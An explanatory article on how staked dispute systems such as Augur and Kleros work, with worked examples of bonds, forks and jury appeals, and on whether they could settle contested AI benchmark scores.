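# Staked dispute systems as judges of contested AI evaluation results, and what burning part of the stake achieves

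## What is a staked dispute, and why might an AI evaluation need one?

A staked dispute is a way to settle a disagreement about a fact by making each side risk money. Someone publishes an answer and locks up a deposit behind it. Anyone who thinks the answer is wrong can lock up a deposit behind a different one, and whoever loses the final ruling loses their deposit. The idea comes from blockchains, which are shared ledgers that many computers keep in sync and that can run small programs called smart contracts. A smart contract can hold both sides of a bet and pay the winner without a bookmaker, but it can't determine who won on its own. Since 2014, developers have designed staked disputes to supply the result, mostly for betting markets. Since 2025, several groups have proposed using them for AI test scores as well.

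### Who settles an argument about a score today

An AI evaluation result is a claim about how a model scored or behaved when tested in a particular way. *Toward Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Yang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) splits such a result into the model, the benchmark (a set of test questions with a scoring rule), the evaluator who runs the test, and the configuration, which covers the prompts, sampling settings and hardware. It also distinguishes the score a run produced from the score the evaluator submitted. These can differ because evaluators make mistakes, pick their best run or invent a number.

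Scores also vary when evaluators are honest. Yang and colleagues put four models of similar size through 50 rounds with matched settings. For the two models whose ranking was least stable, a single pair of runs would rank them in the opposite order from their averages 42% of the time. So two careful evaluators can disagree about which model is better without either having done anything wrong.

Laboratories care about scores because scores attract customers, and investors care because they own shares in the laboratories and their suppliers. In *Who Verifies the Benchmark?*, Pardasani and Singh (2026) blame a benchmark claim for the $589 billion that the chipmaker Nvidia lost in market value on 27 January 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek had reported that its R1 model scored 79.8% on a mathematics test, against 79.2% for OpenAI's o1. But Pardasani and Singh also note that DeepSeek had reported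 a training cost below $6 million, which is a better reason to sell chip shares than a lead of 0.6 points.

People who bet on the scores themselves have a more direct interest. Kalshi, an American exchange for contracts on future events, lets people bet on which company's model will top the coding table of the LiveBench benchmark on the morning of 31 December 2026. Revisions to the table after the deadline do not count under the contract's terms, which the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 described in *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026). Polymarket, a betting market that runs on a blockchain, has a contract that pays if any model reaches a set score on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard by the end of the year. The sums there are still small. Polymarket Explorer's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?* lists $89,000 of trading by 378 people.

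Both contracts make the leaderboard's maintainers the judge, even if they don't want the role. If LiveBench's maintainers discovered in January that the winning model had been trained on their questions, the Kalshi payout would stand. Most published scores lack even that judge. The laboratory reports its own number, and academics or rival leaderboards may re-test the model later, usually for no pay. These outsiders are not always independent. Pardasani and Singh point out that OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a leading mathematics benchmark. A critic who gets a different number can publish it, but nothing obliges the laboratory, or anyone who has already paid out on the old figure, to act on it.

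### From a first answer to a final verdict

*Operator* (Shi and Joo, 2025) describes a full staked dispute process and lists model evaluation as one of its uses. An evaluator runs the benchmarks, publishes the result with its evidence and locks up a *stake*, which is money or tokens (tradable units on a blockchain) that the evaluator loses if the final verdict goes against the result. If nobody objects during the challenge period that follows, the result becomes final and the evaluator gets the stake back.

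Someone who sees an error during that period can post a counter-stake and an argument. The amount needed to overturn the current answer in a given round is the *dispute bond*. A verifier, or a panel of them, then rules for one side. Under Shi and Joo's rules, anyone can challenge the ruling too, which brings in a new verifier, and this repeats until a ruling goes unchallenged for its full challenge period. Verifiers also have stakes, which they can lose.

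The system can give the loser's stake to the winners, or it can *burn* part of it, destroying those tokens so that nobody gets them. The burn share, β, is the fraction of the stake that the system burns. Augur, a betting market on the Ethereum blockchain, sets β at 20%.

The stake punishes a wrong answer and pays the person who exposes it. Shi and Joo give a formula for how large the stake must be to make checking worthwhile. Let B be the evaluator's stake, F the cost of finding and proving an error, and P the probability that there is an error to find. If the challenger collects the whole stake, checking pays on average when P × B is greater than F, so the stake must be larger than F/P. Suppose that re-running a benchmark and documenting a fault costs $5,000 and that one result in four is wrong. The stake must then exceed $20,000 before anyone has a financial reason to check.

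Shi and Joo mention only briefly that the challenger may also have to post a bond, but a bond greatly affects whether challenging is profitable. If the evaluator stakes $24,000, a challenger who posts nothing makes $1,000 on an average check. A challenger who must match the $24,000 before knowing whether the result is wrong loses $17,000 on average. Challenging is then profitable only for someone who is at least 60% sure of winning. A challenger who can check first and stake afterwards avoids most of that risk, but only if the ruling is predictable once the facts are known. Shi and Joo assume that it is. Their argument requires that somebody can detect and demonstrate any error at a finite cost, and they would limit the system to tasks for which this holds.

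### Why pay people for agreeing with each other?

Somebody still has to give the ruling. An *oracle* is a system that supplies an answer about the outside world to a contract that acts on it, and the simplest oracle is one trusted person or company. Designers of blockchain systems have mostly wanted to avoid relying on a single judge, because that creates a single point of failure and is open to censorship. They instead ask many people who do not know each other and pay those whose answers match.

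The reasoning goes back to the game theorist Thomas Schelling. Buterin (2014), in *SchellingCoin*, explains it with two prisoners in separate rooms who receive the same list of eight numbers, including 14237, 59049 and 100000, and are released only if they both choose the same one. If they picked at random, they would have a one in eight chance of matching. Buterin expects them to do much better, because most people choose 100000. It looks special, and each prisoner expects the other to notice. A *Schelling point* is an answer people choose because they expect others to choose it, when they are rewarded for matching but cannot communicate.

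A question of fact can take the place of the list of numbers. The example in *Kleros* (Lesaege, George and Ast, 2021) is whether it rained in Paris this morning. Everyone who holds a certain token votes in secret. Those who voted with the majority gain 10% of their tokens, and the rest lose 10%. A voter who thinks the majority will tell the truth with probability p can expect to gain 10% × (2p − 1) of their tokens by telling it too, which is positive when p is above one half. Each voter has reason to expect the truth from the others, because it is the one answer that strangers can all find without talking to each other.

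The weakness is that the payment doesn't depend on the actual weather. A voter who expects most people to report rain does best by reporting rain, even if none fell. Buterin thought that someone with 49% of the votes could probably win by announcing a false answer in advance, because others would follow for fear of ending up in the minority. *Decentralized Common Knowledge Oracles* (2019) rightly calls it a "hope" that the truth will be the Schelling point.

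Yang and colleagues studied a version of the problem in AI scoring with their own system, CoEvalChain, which requires evaluators to stake tokens and pays them according to how close they come to the median score. The researchers assume that evaluators will gravitate to the honest score, but say this assumption does not by itself establish truthful reporting. To test collusion, they took 100 existing scores for one model on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and replaced some of them with the same inflated score. Ten false reports raised the combined score from 71.90 to 72.70, above a rival model's 72.46. With fifty false reports, the outlier filter kept all fifty and removed forty of the fifty honest ones. The published margin of error shrank even though the combined score had moved further from the truth.

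Even without collusion, the truth can serve as a Schelling point only if voters can see it and expect other voters to see the same thing. A *crisp question* is one that nearly all informed, honest people would answer the same way given the available evidence. Whether it rained in Paris is crisp enough. Steptoe's *It's Not on the House* describes a case that was not crisp, involving contracts on who would perform at a Super Bowl. Cardi B appeared in Bad Bunny's halftime show, dancing and mouthing the lyrics without a microphone. Polymarket ruled that this was a performance, while Kalshi, where trading had passed $47 million, read its own terms more conservatively. The disagreement was over what "perform" meant, so more footage would not have helped.

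### From SchellingCoin to Augur and Kleros

Buterin, a founder of Ethereum, published SchellingCoin in March 2014 as a way to supply smart contracts with facts such as the dollar price of a currency or the temperature in Berlin. Each participant first submits a hash, a code computed from the answer that doesn't reveal it, and then discloses the answer in the next round, so that nobody can copy. The system sorts the answers and pays everyone between the 25th and the 75th percentile. In this first version, participants outside that range forfeited nothing. But Buterin also sketched an arrangement for long computations that is close to a staked dispute over a benchmark run. One machine does the work, a deposit and harsh penalties discourage cheating, and anyone who redoes the work and finds a fault can send it to a vote.

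Paul Sztorc's Truthcoin, a design for a betting market on Bitcoin, appeared in the same year. In the project summary *Truthcoin*, published under the name psztorc, votes count for more if the voter has agreed with the consensus now and in the past. Sztorc made a stronger claim for this design than Buterin had for SchellingCoin. He claimed that, in theory, unanimous honesty would be the only outcome in which no voter could gain by changing their answer alone. A later white paper, *Truthcoin Peer-to-Peer Oracle System and Prediction Marketplace* (Sztorc, 2015), describes the voters as "self-selected, anonymous, greedy users", which suggests that the design was meant to need little goodwill from them.

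*SoK*, a survey of these markets by Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark, contrasts Truthcoin with an academic design, also from 2014, that left the outcome to trusted arbiters. Augur followed Truthcoin's approach. In its revised white paper, *Augur* (2019), holders of its REP token can dispute an outcome with larger and larger bonds, and as a last resort the token splits into one version per possible answer. Kleros, which Lesaege and colleagues present as a modified SchellingCoin, draws jurors at random from people who have staked its token and lets the losing side appeal. Polymarket, now much better known than either, calls a token vote only when someone disputes a proposed outcome. Such a system has a report layer, which produces the first answer, and a separate dispute layer, which can overturn it.

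Proposals for AI testing borrow from these ideas. In *TRUST* (2026), both test sponsors and model providers put up stakes, and a sponsor who supplies a poor test loses tokens. In *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025), reviewers re-run the scoring on a small random sample of a live test and compare it with the logs, and the public can inspect the whole test once it is retired. Pardasani and Singh apply the hash-and-reveal method to AI models that grade other models, so that a grader commits to a score before learning whose answer it was. The hash lets others check that nobody changed the score afterwards, but not that the score was right, which is usually what people dispute.

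### A laboratory, a score and a challenger

Suppose a laboratory reports that its model M scored 82% on test B under a published protocol. A contract pays out if the score is at least 80%. A challenger says the true figure is 74%, because some of the test items were in M's training data.

If leaked items raised M's score from 74% to 82%, as the challenger claims, they must make up about 31% of the test. This assumes that they were as hard as the other items and that M now answers all of them correctly. The share would be larger if M remembers them imperfectly. Re-running the test won't settle the dispute, because a model that has seen the items will score about 82% again. The laboratory and the challenger could both be right, since one is describing M's score under the protocol and the other what M would have scored on questions it had never seen. The contract's wording determines which score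 counts, and finding the score on unseen questions takes evidence about the training data that outsiders seldom have.

Some people hold the contract and stand to gain from a verdict, apart from the stakes inside the dispute system. That gain is their *outside interest*, and if it is large enough, they may be willing to lose a stake to get the ruling they want. This raises the question of whether burning part of the losing stake makes such manipulation too costly. A second question is whether paying people to agree still works when the answer is not clear-cut, as it may well not be for the challenger's 74%.

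## How does Augur settle a dispute?

Suppose the contract on model M is an Augur market on whether M scored at least 80% on test B. Traders buy Yes and No shares in pairs. Each pair ties up one DAI, a token designed to be worth a dollar, and whoever holds the winning share can collect that DAI, minus fees. Augur's contracts hold the money until the answer is final. The developers' 2019 white paper, *Augur*, describes the current procedure, version 2. It still applied in 2026, when Augur had its first fork.

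### The first report

The market's creator writes the question, sets an end time, and names a resolution source, which for a benchmark score might be the official leaderboard. The creator also names a designated reporter to give the first answer. According to Augur's *Market Resolution Explained*, creators typically name themselves for this role. The laboratory could therefore create the market on M and then report its own score.

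The question's creator puts down two deposits. The first is a validity bond, which the creator loses if the question turns out to be defective. The second is the creator bond, paid in REP, which becomes the stake behind the designated reporter's answer. If that reporter doesn't answer within 24 hours, anyone can report instead, and the creator forfeits the creator bond, which becomes the stake behind the first answer given. Whoever gives that answer collects the bond if the answer stands, without risking any money.

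The creator bond can be as low as 0.35 REP. Augur raises the bond, at most doubling it each week, when more than 1% of designated reporters miss the deadline or give an answer that later loses. Williams (2026), in *Augur (REP) Trading 7.5% Lower Over Last 7 Days*, put the price of REP at about $0.88 on 5 June 2026, which makes the minimum bond worth about 31 cents. That is a trivial penalty for a false report in a market with thousands of dollars in it, so accuracy depends almost entirely on somebody disputing false reports.

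### Disputing back and forth

The first answer is tentative. For the next 24 hours, anyone who holds REP can stake it on a different answer, and several people can pool their REP to fill the dispute bond. If they fill it, their answer becomes the tentative one and a new round of up to seven days begins. If they fall short, the existing answer becomes final and they get their REP back, having lost only the use of it for a few days.

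The size of the bond is

B = 2A − 3S

where A is all the stake on the market at the start of the round and S is the stake already on the challenger's answer.

Suppose the laboratory reports Yes with a stake of 0.35 REP. Nobody has staked on No yet, so overturning Yes takes 2 × 0.35 = 0.70 REP. The total is now 1.05 REP, of which 0.35 is on Yes. To restore Yes, the laboratory needs 2 × 1.05 − 3 × 0.35 = 1.05 REP. The next No bond is 2.10 REP, and the next Yes bond is 4.20 REP. From the second round onwards, each bond equals everything staked so far, so the total doubles each time.

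| Round | Answer the bond supports | Bond (REP) | Stake on Yes afterwards | Stake on No afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First report | Yes | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 1 | No | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| 2 | Yes | 1.05 | 1.40 | 0.70 |
| 3 | No | 2.10 | 1.40 | 2.80 |
| 4 | Yes | 4.20 | 5.60 | 2.80 |
| 5 | No | 8.40 | 5.60 | 11.20 |
| 13 | No | 2,150 | 1,434 | 2,867 |
| 14 | Yes | 4,301 | 5,734 | 2,867 |
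| 19 | No | 137,626 | 91,750 | 183,501 |
| 20 | Yes | 275,251 | 367,002 | 183,501 |

After every successful dispute, the new tentative answer has exactly twice as much stake as all the other answers together. Before the round, the stake on the other answers is A − S, and it can't change during the round because Augur returns any bond that isn't full. Filling the bond of 2A − 3S raises the stake on the challenger's answer from S to 2A − 2S, which is twice A − S. If nobody overturns the new answer, the market closes with the stakes still at two to one.

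The ratio fixes the winners' return at 40%. The losers forfeit half as much REP as the winners staked, Augur burns a fifth of the forfeited REP, and the winners share the rest. The return is the same whether they staked in the first round or the nineteenth, but they can't know in advance how long their REP will be locked up or what it will be worth in dollars when they get it back.

People who support the current answer can also stake REP in advance. Augur holds this REP in reserve and uses it to dispute on their behalf if another answer takes the lead. They earn the 40% only if Augur uses the reserve and their answer wins. If their answer loses, they forfeit the REP.

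### A limit of 20 rounds

Augur forks when somebody fills a dispute bond of at least 275,000 REP, which is 2.5% of the 11 million REP that exist. If the first stake is 0.35 REP and two answers keep replacing each other, the bond in round n is 1.05 × 2ⁿ⁻² REP from round 2 onwards. The bond is 137,626 REP in round 19 and first exceeds the threshold in round 20, at 275,251 REP. The dispute therefore either stops before somebody fills the round 20 bond or ends in a fork.

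No other course takes more rounds. A larger first stake scales up every later bond. A third answer also shortens the dispute, because it starts with no stake behind it and so needs a larger bond. In round 3 of the example, another No bond costs 2.10 REP, but a bond for an answer that nobody has backed yet costs 4.20. A dispute can exceed the 20-round limit only if a different market forks first, which interrupts the dispute and resets it.

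In version 1 of *Augur*, every round lasted seven days. Version 2 lets the next round start immediately while the bonds are small. Once somebody fills a bond of at least 0.02% of all REP (2,200 REP), the next round waits until the next weekly window starts. In the example, this happens after round 14, with six rounds to go. Augur's *Reporting & Disputing FAQ* describes the slower phase as beginning when a market is within eight rounds of a possible fork.

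The delay gives honest holders time to raise money. Otherwise an attacker with a large reserve of REP could fill a bond and win because the other side couldn't collect 100,000 REP in time. But the delay can also make a dispute very slow. If each side waits until near the end of every round, 20 rounds take roughly 20 weeks. A dispute over which model led a leaderboard on 31 December could remain open until May, and a fork could then extend it into July. The companies would probably have replaced the models by then.

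### What happens in a fork?

A fork ends the bidding and makes every REP holder choose an answer. Augur creates a separate "universe" for each possible answer, with its own markets and its own version of REP. A fork over the market on M would create three universes, for Yes, No and Invalid (the answer for defective questions). Once the original universe locks, people can still trade shares in its existing markets, but those markets can't pay out and no one can create new ones there.

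Holders have 60 days to migrate their REP to one of the new universes. Migration is one-way, so a token that has gone to the Yes universe can never move to No. The universe that receives the most REP wins, and its answer settles the market. If more than half of all REP reaches one universe early, the result is final immediately, although the remaining holders can still migrate until day 60. REP left in the old universe after day 60 stays there permanently, and the developers expect it to lose all its value.

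REP staked on Yes or No during the dispute can move only to the universe for that answer. Stakers get it back there with 40% extra in newly created tokens, according to *Migratable objects in Augur*. Even those who backed a false answer get the bonus, in the false universe's REP. Augur takes nothing from the losing side in a fork, so the losers suffer only if their version of REP becomes worthless.

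When a blockchain itself splits, the owner of a coin has one coin on each side and can wait to see which side survives. An Augur holder who migrates early, by contrast, might choose a universe that everyone else abandons, and one who never migrates loses everything. The developers accept that this burdens holders, but argue that the system needs it because a fork can reveal the truth only if holders have to report it.

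A fork, which the white paper *Augur* calls "the nuclear option", also delays other markets. Augur suspends their disputes and releases the REP staked on them, apart from the first reporters' stakes, so that its owners can migrate it. Markets without a final answer can move only to the winning universe, where their disputes start again. If Augur were settling hundreds of AI scores at once, a dispute over one of them could delay payment on all the others for two months.

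### Why would holders choose the true universe?

A holder could migrate to whichever universe looks likely to win, whether or not its answer is true. The developers think this would be a mistake, because REP gets its value from entitling holders to a share of the fees from Augur's markets. Traders will not want to bet in a universe where the token holders have lied about a result, since the holders might lie about the next one too. Without traders, nobody will pay to create markets there, so that universe's REP will earn no fees and be worth nothing.

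The developers apply this argument even to a false universe that wins the fork. An attacker might migrate enough REP to make Yes the official answer on model M and then collect on a large holding of Yes shares. All the REP used in the attack would become worthless. Whether the attacker still profits depends on how the total value of REP compares with the money in the markets.

The argument is persuasive when the fact is well known. If holders ruled that the wrong candidate had won a presidential election, traders would have good reason to leave. The argument is weaker for a benchmark score, because most of Augur's traders would never have looked at the evidence on whether M had seen the test questions, and someone who bets on football might reasonably stay in whichever universe had the most users. The value of REP in the true universe depends on holders expecting other people to go there.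 Buterin relied on the same kind of expectation in SchellingCoin, though Augur has more money behind it.

If everyone expects the true universe to keep its value, forks should hardly ever happen. Whether a dispute ends early or goes all the way to a fork, someone who stakes on the truth earns 40% and someone who stakes on a falsehood loses. A false answer should therefore attract challengers quickly, and a liar who expects a challenge has no reason to post the next bond, or even the first. The developers compare this to relying on a credible threat and believe it is "sufficient to guarantee" that holders will successfully dispute every false answer.

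That is too strong, because it requires holders with enough spare REP to be watching every market in every window, including markets on subjects they know nothing about. Each week, Augur divides its fees among those who staked in a dispute or bought a "participation token". These tokens are the main way Augur pays fees to REP holders, and they give holders a reason to check in weekly. But when there is little trading, there are few fees to divide. The developers also assume that at least half of all REP would migrate to the true universe in a fork, and they acknowledge that they can't guarantee it.

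For years there was no evidence of whether Augur's deterrent worked. Before version 2 launched, Crowdfund Insider quoted the developers as saying that no market in version 1 had ever come near the forking threshold. The deterrent may have worked, or the markets may have been too small to be worth attacking.

### Questions that deserve no answer

Every Augur market has Invalid as a possible answer. Reporters are supposed to choose it when the question is ambiguous or subjective, when none of the listed answers is correct, or when nobody could know the answer by the end date. If Invalid wins, each share in a yes-or-no market pays half a DAI. In a market on a number, such as M's exact score, Augur pays out as if the result were halfway between the lowest and highest values the market allowed.

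Traders can still gain or lose money when a market is ruled Invalid. Someone who paid 0.30 DAI for a No share gets 0.50 back, while the person who paid 0.70 for the matching Yes share loses 0.20. Anyone holding shares in an unlikely answer therefore has a financial reason to argue that the question is badly worded. The market's creator loses the validity bond, and Augur increases that bond for future markets if more than 1% of recent ones were ruled Invalid. This gives creators a reason to write clear questions, although a creator could still profit from a bad one by gaining enough from trading.

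Invalid seems the natural ruling on model M if the contract didn't say whether leaked test items count, but people often disagree about whether a question is ambiguous. The developers cite a market that the betting site TradeSports ran in 2006 on whether North Korea would fire a missile that landed outside its own airspace by the end of July. North Korea did so on 5 July, and US government sources confirmed it to the press. But the contract required confirmation from the Department of Defense, which hadn't given it, so TradeSports ruled that the conditions had not been met.

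TradeSports could impose its reading because it was a company running its own website. On Augur, REP holders who went by the missile itself and those who went by the contract's wording might have staked against each other all the way to a fork. The developers concede that REP could then keep some value in more than one universe. That would seriously weaken the deterrent, which relies on tokens staked on the wrong answer becoming worthless. If both answers are defensible, people on both sides can stake heavily and expect to keep much of their money.

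Even a clear question can be hard to settle fairly if its resolution source changes. The white paper gives the example of a market creator, Serena, who names her own website as the source. She reports answer A and then edits the site to show B. When honest holders dispute in favour of B, Serena changes the site back to A. She can repeat this in every round, and some honest holders will lose money whichever answer wins. The developers recommend publicising such markets so that reporters can agree on Invalid.

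A benchmark leaderboard could cause the same trouble even if no one is dishonest. If its maintainers corrected a score during a dispute, people who had staked on the old score in good faith would be on the losing side. A contract can avoid this by using the leaderboard as it stood at a specified time, as Kalshi's LiveBench contract does, but it then ignores genuine corrections made afterward.

### The Moon Fork

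Augur's first fork was deliberate. In June 2025 Micah Zoltu, a software developer and one of the white paper's five authors, began collecting REP to stage an attack on the system. Omelchenko reported in *REP Jumps 50% in a Week as Dev Gets Community Support* that the fund had reached 200,000 REP by 24 October. Contributors knew they would lose their REP, because the plan was to back the losing answer.

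Zoltu hoped a fork would reduce REP holders to "people who are actually paying attention", since anyone who fails to migrate loses their REP. Zoltu also pointed out that nobody had ever seen the mechanism work, and that Augur had no active markets for a fork to disrupt. The Lituus Foundation, which pays for Augur's current development, supported the idea of a test but said it would not take part in the fork. Augur's announcement, which Longterm Wiki's *Augur Protocol* dates to 14 November 2025, presented the test as a way to demonstrate the process and prepare holders for future forks.

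The organisers first had to write new software, because Augur's old interface no longer loaded properly. Zoltu expected the disputes to take 12 to 20 weeks, followed by two months of migration. They used a market connected with Artemis II, NASA's mission to fly astronauts around the Moon, and the event was called the Moon Fork. In a progress update, Augur described the disputes as an eight-week "Escalation Game", in which holders staked against the attacker until one side ran out of money or the market forked. Coindar's *Augur (REP) Feed* listed the fork for 4 June 2026, after a final window for a bond of 275,000 REP. If the eight weeks were continuous, they began in early April.

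The size of Zoltu's fund gives a good idea of which side staked which bonds. On the schedule that starts from 0.35 REP, the side that fills the odd-numbered bonds stakes 183,501 REP in total, which the fund's 200,000 REP would cover. The other side stakes 367,002 REP, including the last and largest bond of 275,251 REP. So unless the attackers raised more money later, the fork needed defenders willing to stake about twice as much as the attackers did. The defenders stood to earn a 40% return, and they knew that their opponents intended to lose.

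They would have struggled to buy that much REP at short notice. Williams gives the total value of all REP on 5 June as $9.72 million, but only about $11,500 worth was traded each day. The last bond was worth some $242,000, or three weeks of trading. The defence therefore depended on people who already owned large amounts of REP, because a 40% return attracts newcomers only if they can get the token. This limitation is easy to miss in the white paper's argument about profit-seeking challengers.

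Augur later announced that the fork had been triggered. The Defiant's *Augur Unveils Augur Lituus To Solve Prediction Markets' Biggest Unanswered Question*, a promotional article, called it a test under "real economic conditions". This is partly true, because holders risked real money and those who ignored the fork stood to lose their REP. But Augur had no active markets, so the attackers could have stolen little with a false verdict, and they were volunteers who had announced the attack a year in advance. The test could show whether the contracts worked and whether holders took part, but not whether the threat of worthless REP would deter someone with millions of dollars at stake.

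The 60 days ended in early August. CoinGecko now lists the token as REPV2_YES_1, which suggests that people kept using the Yes universe. If the test went to plan, the attackers had staked on No or Invalid and lost their deposits. CoinMarketCap still carries a notice that Augur is "forking summer 2026". It shows a record low price of $0.16 on 1 October and no trading in the latest 24 hours. It also lists the full supply of 11 million REP, so it may be tracking the old token that some holders left behind.

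Neither listing shows how much REP migrated to each universe. For this fork, those amounts matter more than which answer won, because everyone could tell which side was the staged attack. The white paper assumes that nearly all REP will leave the old universe and that at least half will reach the true one. If much less than that migrated after a year of publicity, an attacker who gave no warning would need far less REP to win a fork than the developers assumed.

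## How does Kleros settle a dispute?

Kleros draws a small jury at random to rule on the case. A side that dislikes the ruling can pay for a new hearing before a jury about twice as large, but the payment doesn't count as a vote for either answer. Augur, by contrast, settles a dispute by counting tokens, and anyone who wants to change the leading answer has to stake more tokens than its supporters.

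William George, Kleros's research director, explains in *Forking in effort-intensive Schelling game systems* that juries are small because reading a case can take real work, and it would be wasteful for every token holder to do it. He also expects honest jurors to reach different answers in a fair number of cases.

Lesaege and colleagues published a white paper in September 2019 and a longer "yellow paper" in July 2021. The yellow paper separates the rules then in force from those planned for later. Unless stated otherwise, the rules below are from version 1, which has run on Ethereum since 2018 and also runs on Gnosis Chain, a cheaper blockchain. The developers released a beta of version 2 in November 2024, according to Kleros's yearly update (2026), and were still simplifying its contracts in May 2026.

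### Choosing a court and drawing a jury

A contract that uses Kleros names a court and a number of jurors in advance. The courts form a tree, with a General Court at the root and specialised courts below it for subjects such as translation or blockchain software. According to its current FAQ, Kleros has 23 courts and more than 760 active jurors. A contract on model M could use one of the technical courts, or Kleros's token holders could vote to create a court for AI evaluations.

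Each court has a written policy for how jurors should decide. George's *Parameterization for Kleros courts* advises policy writers to anticipate ambiguous cases. A policy for AI evaluations could specify whether leaked test questions count against a score, which would settle part of the argument between the laboratory and the challenger in advance.

People become jurors by staking PNK, Kleros's token, in the courts of their choice. Nobody checks their identity or qualifications. The developers expect people who don't understand a subject to vote against the final ruling too often, lose tokens and leave. This filter works only if most of the other jurors understand the subject.

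A person's chance of being drawn as a juror is proportional to the PNK they stake in the court. In an example from Lesaege and colleagues, six people stake 10,000 tokens between them and the system draws five tokens at random. One person owns two of the five, so they get two votes and have twice as much to lose as a juror with one vote. Because the same person can be drawn more than once, nobody gains by splitting their tokens among many accounts.

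A large token holder in Kleros therefore still gets more jury seats on average, but can't simply outvote everyone else. *Accord* (2026), a design for a similar court on the Solana blockchain, contrasts a drawn jury with a direct token vote, which it calls a "weighted plutocracy".

### What jurors can win and lose

The two sides submit evidence, and the jurors then vote and give a short written reason. They can also vote "refuse to arbitrate", which is similar to Invalid in Augur. Jurors can't withdraw from a hard case, and they lose some PNK if they miss the deadline.

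Kleros compares every vote with the final ruling, which is the ruling of the last jury to hear the case. A juror who voted differently loses a fixed deposit, which is a percentage of the court's minimum stake. The jurors in the same round who voted with the final ruling divide the lost deposits and the round's fees equally. A juror whose side won in the first round can therefore lose the deposit if a later jury reverses that ruling.

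Suppose three jurors hear the case on M for a fee of $20 each, and each has PNK worth $70 at risk. If they all vote with the final ruling, each gets $20. If one doesn't, that juror loses the $70 and the other two get $65 each.

The deposit has to be large enough to make voting without reading the case unprofitable. Lesaege and colleagues put the average profit of a lazy juror at

(t/p) × (f + D) × (1 − (1 − p)^M) − D

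where f is the fee, D the deposit and M the number of jurors. A juror who reads the case matches the final ruling with probability p, and one who doesn't read it matches with probability t. The formula assumes that all the other jurors read the case and vote independently.

George estimated p at 90% in one court that mostly ruled on which tokens belonged on a list. About 70% of its rulings were "reject", so a juror who always voted "reject" would have had a t of about 70%. With these figures and three jurors, the deposit must be at least 3.5 times the fee, which gives the $70 above. A juror who reads the case can expect about $20, minus the cost of the work.

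Kleros burns neither lost deposits nor lost appeal fees, so the burn share β is zero. The deposits go to other jurors, and the fees go to jurors and to the people who paid for the winning side. The yellow paper proposes burning only for people who submit false values to a possible future random number generator. Lesaege and colleagues let token holders decide what happens to the deposits if nobody in a round voted for the final answer.

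When honest jurors split on a hard case, Kleros moves deposits from some of them to the others, so their income becomes less steady but barely falls on average. If Kleros burned part of those deposits, jurors as a group would lose money on every ambiguous case.

### Are the votes secret?

Lesaege and colleagues describe jurors hiding their votes until voting ends, using the hash-and-reveal method that Buterin proposed for SchellingCoin. In practice this is an optional setting, and most courts leave it off. Kleros's FAQ lists only the General Court on Gnosis Chain and the two Spanish General Courts as using it. In the other courts, jurors who vote late can see earlier votes.

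Public voting is a serious departure from the theory of Schelling points, which requires that people can't consult each other. George defends it by arguing that hidden votes force jurors to come back a second time, which they may forget to do, and that appeals discourage copying. If two jurors have publicly voted for a false answer and the third expects a later jury to reverse them, the third does best by voting for the truth, because after the reversal that juror collects all the fees and both lost deposits.

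But this holds only if somebody appeals, and George says that most cases end without an appeal. In those cases, the third juror does better by copying the other two. George accepts that hidden votes matter more in courts where appeals are unlikely. Token holders approved a Curation Court with hidden votes. However, the transaction to create it seemed to name the wrong parent court, and Kleros (2026) reported in May that developers were redrafting the proposal.

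### Paying for a larger jury

Each appeal brings in twice the previous number of jurors plus one, so a jury of three is followed by juries of seven, fifteen and thirty-one. The new jury always outnumbers all the earlier ones combined.

In most applications, both sides have to put up money for an appeal, even though only one of them wants it. The eventual winner gets its fees back, so the loser must already have paid enough to cover the jurors. In the guide to appeals that Kleros wrote for its first curated list, if the next jury costs x, the side that lost the last round pays 3x and the side that won it pays 2x. The jurors receive x, and the remaining 4x goes to whoever funded the side that finally wins. George describes somewhat lower amounts in more recent applications, with the last loser paying 2x to 3x and the last winner 1.5x to 2x.

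Anyone can contribute to either side's share. This protects a party that won the first round but can't afford to keep defending the ruling against a rich opponent. Outsiders who fund the last winner double their money if that side wins again, while those who fund the last loser gain only 33% if the next jury reverses the ruling. The returns differ because the last loser's side has to pay more. Funding the last winner is therefore profitable on average if its chance of final victory is above 50%, but funding an appeal is profitable only if the chance of a reversal is above 75%.

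If neither side raises its full share, the ruling stands. If only one does, that side wins without another vote, and anything the other side had collected goes to the people who funded the winner. The side that won the last vote has a later deadline than the side that lost, so its supporters can wait to see whether they need to pay. A correct ruling can still be overturned if nobody is watching, much as a false answer can stand in Augur if nobody disputes it.

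The default rule also permits an attack on the jurors. An attacker who happens to get two of the three seats can vote for the false answer and then fund the true one. Honest people don't want to pay for the false side, so the true answer wins by default. But the last jury voted for the false answer, so Kleros takes the honest juror's deposit and gives it to the attacker. George chooses fees and deposits so that the honest juror can fund the false side, lose that money in the appeal and recover more from the attacker's deposits. In version 2, the developers plan to have the court itself record which side paid.

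### Three juries for model M

Suppose the first jury rules for the laboratory. The challenger appeals, and a jury of seven rules for the challenger. The laboratory then appeals, but a jury of fifteen also rules for the challenger, and neither side appeals again. Each juror costs $20 in every round. In the first round, each side deposits the full cost of the jury, which is one of the arrangements a contract can use.

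| Jurors | Jurors' fees | Laboratory's side pays | Challenger's side pays | Ruling for | Chance that a 30% holder gets most seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $60 | $60 | $60 | Laboratory | 21.6% |
| 7 | $140 | $280 | $420 | Challenger | 12.6% |
| 15 | $300 | $900 | $600 | Challenger | 5.0% |

The laboratory's side loses $1,240. Jurors receive $500 of it, and the challenger's side makes a $740 profit on the $1,080 it put up.

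The last column shows how often a party with 30% of the PNK staked in the court would win a majority of seats by luck. The chance is better than one in five with a jury of three and below 1% with a jury of 31. A lucky early draw therefore helps an attacker little if the other side appeals, unless the attacker also bribes jurors.

These percentages assume that every other juror votes against the attacker. If one in ten of them votes the attacker's way by honest mistake, the attacker's chances rise to 31%, 23% and 15%. If more than 29% of them vote the attacker's way, the attacker will probably win, and each enlargement of the jury makes that more likely. George notes that even without an attacker, a small jury will usually find the majority view when jurors are split 70 to 30, but often won't when they are split 55 to 45. Enlarging the jury reduces errors caused by an unlucky draw of jurors,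 but not disagreement caused by an unclear question.

### Where the appeals end

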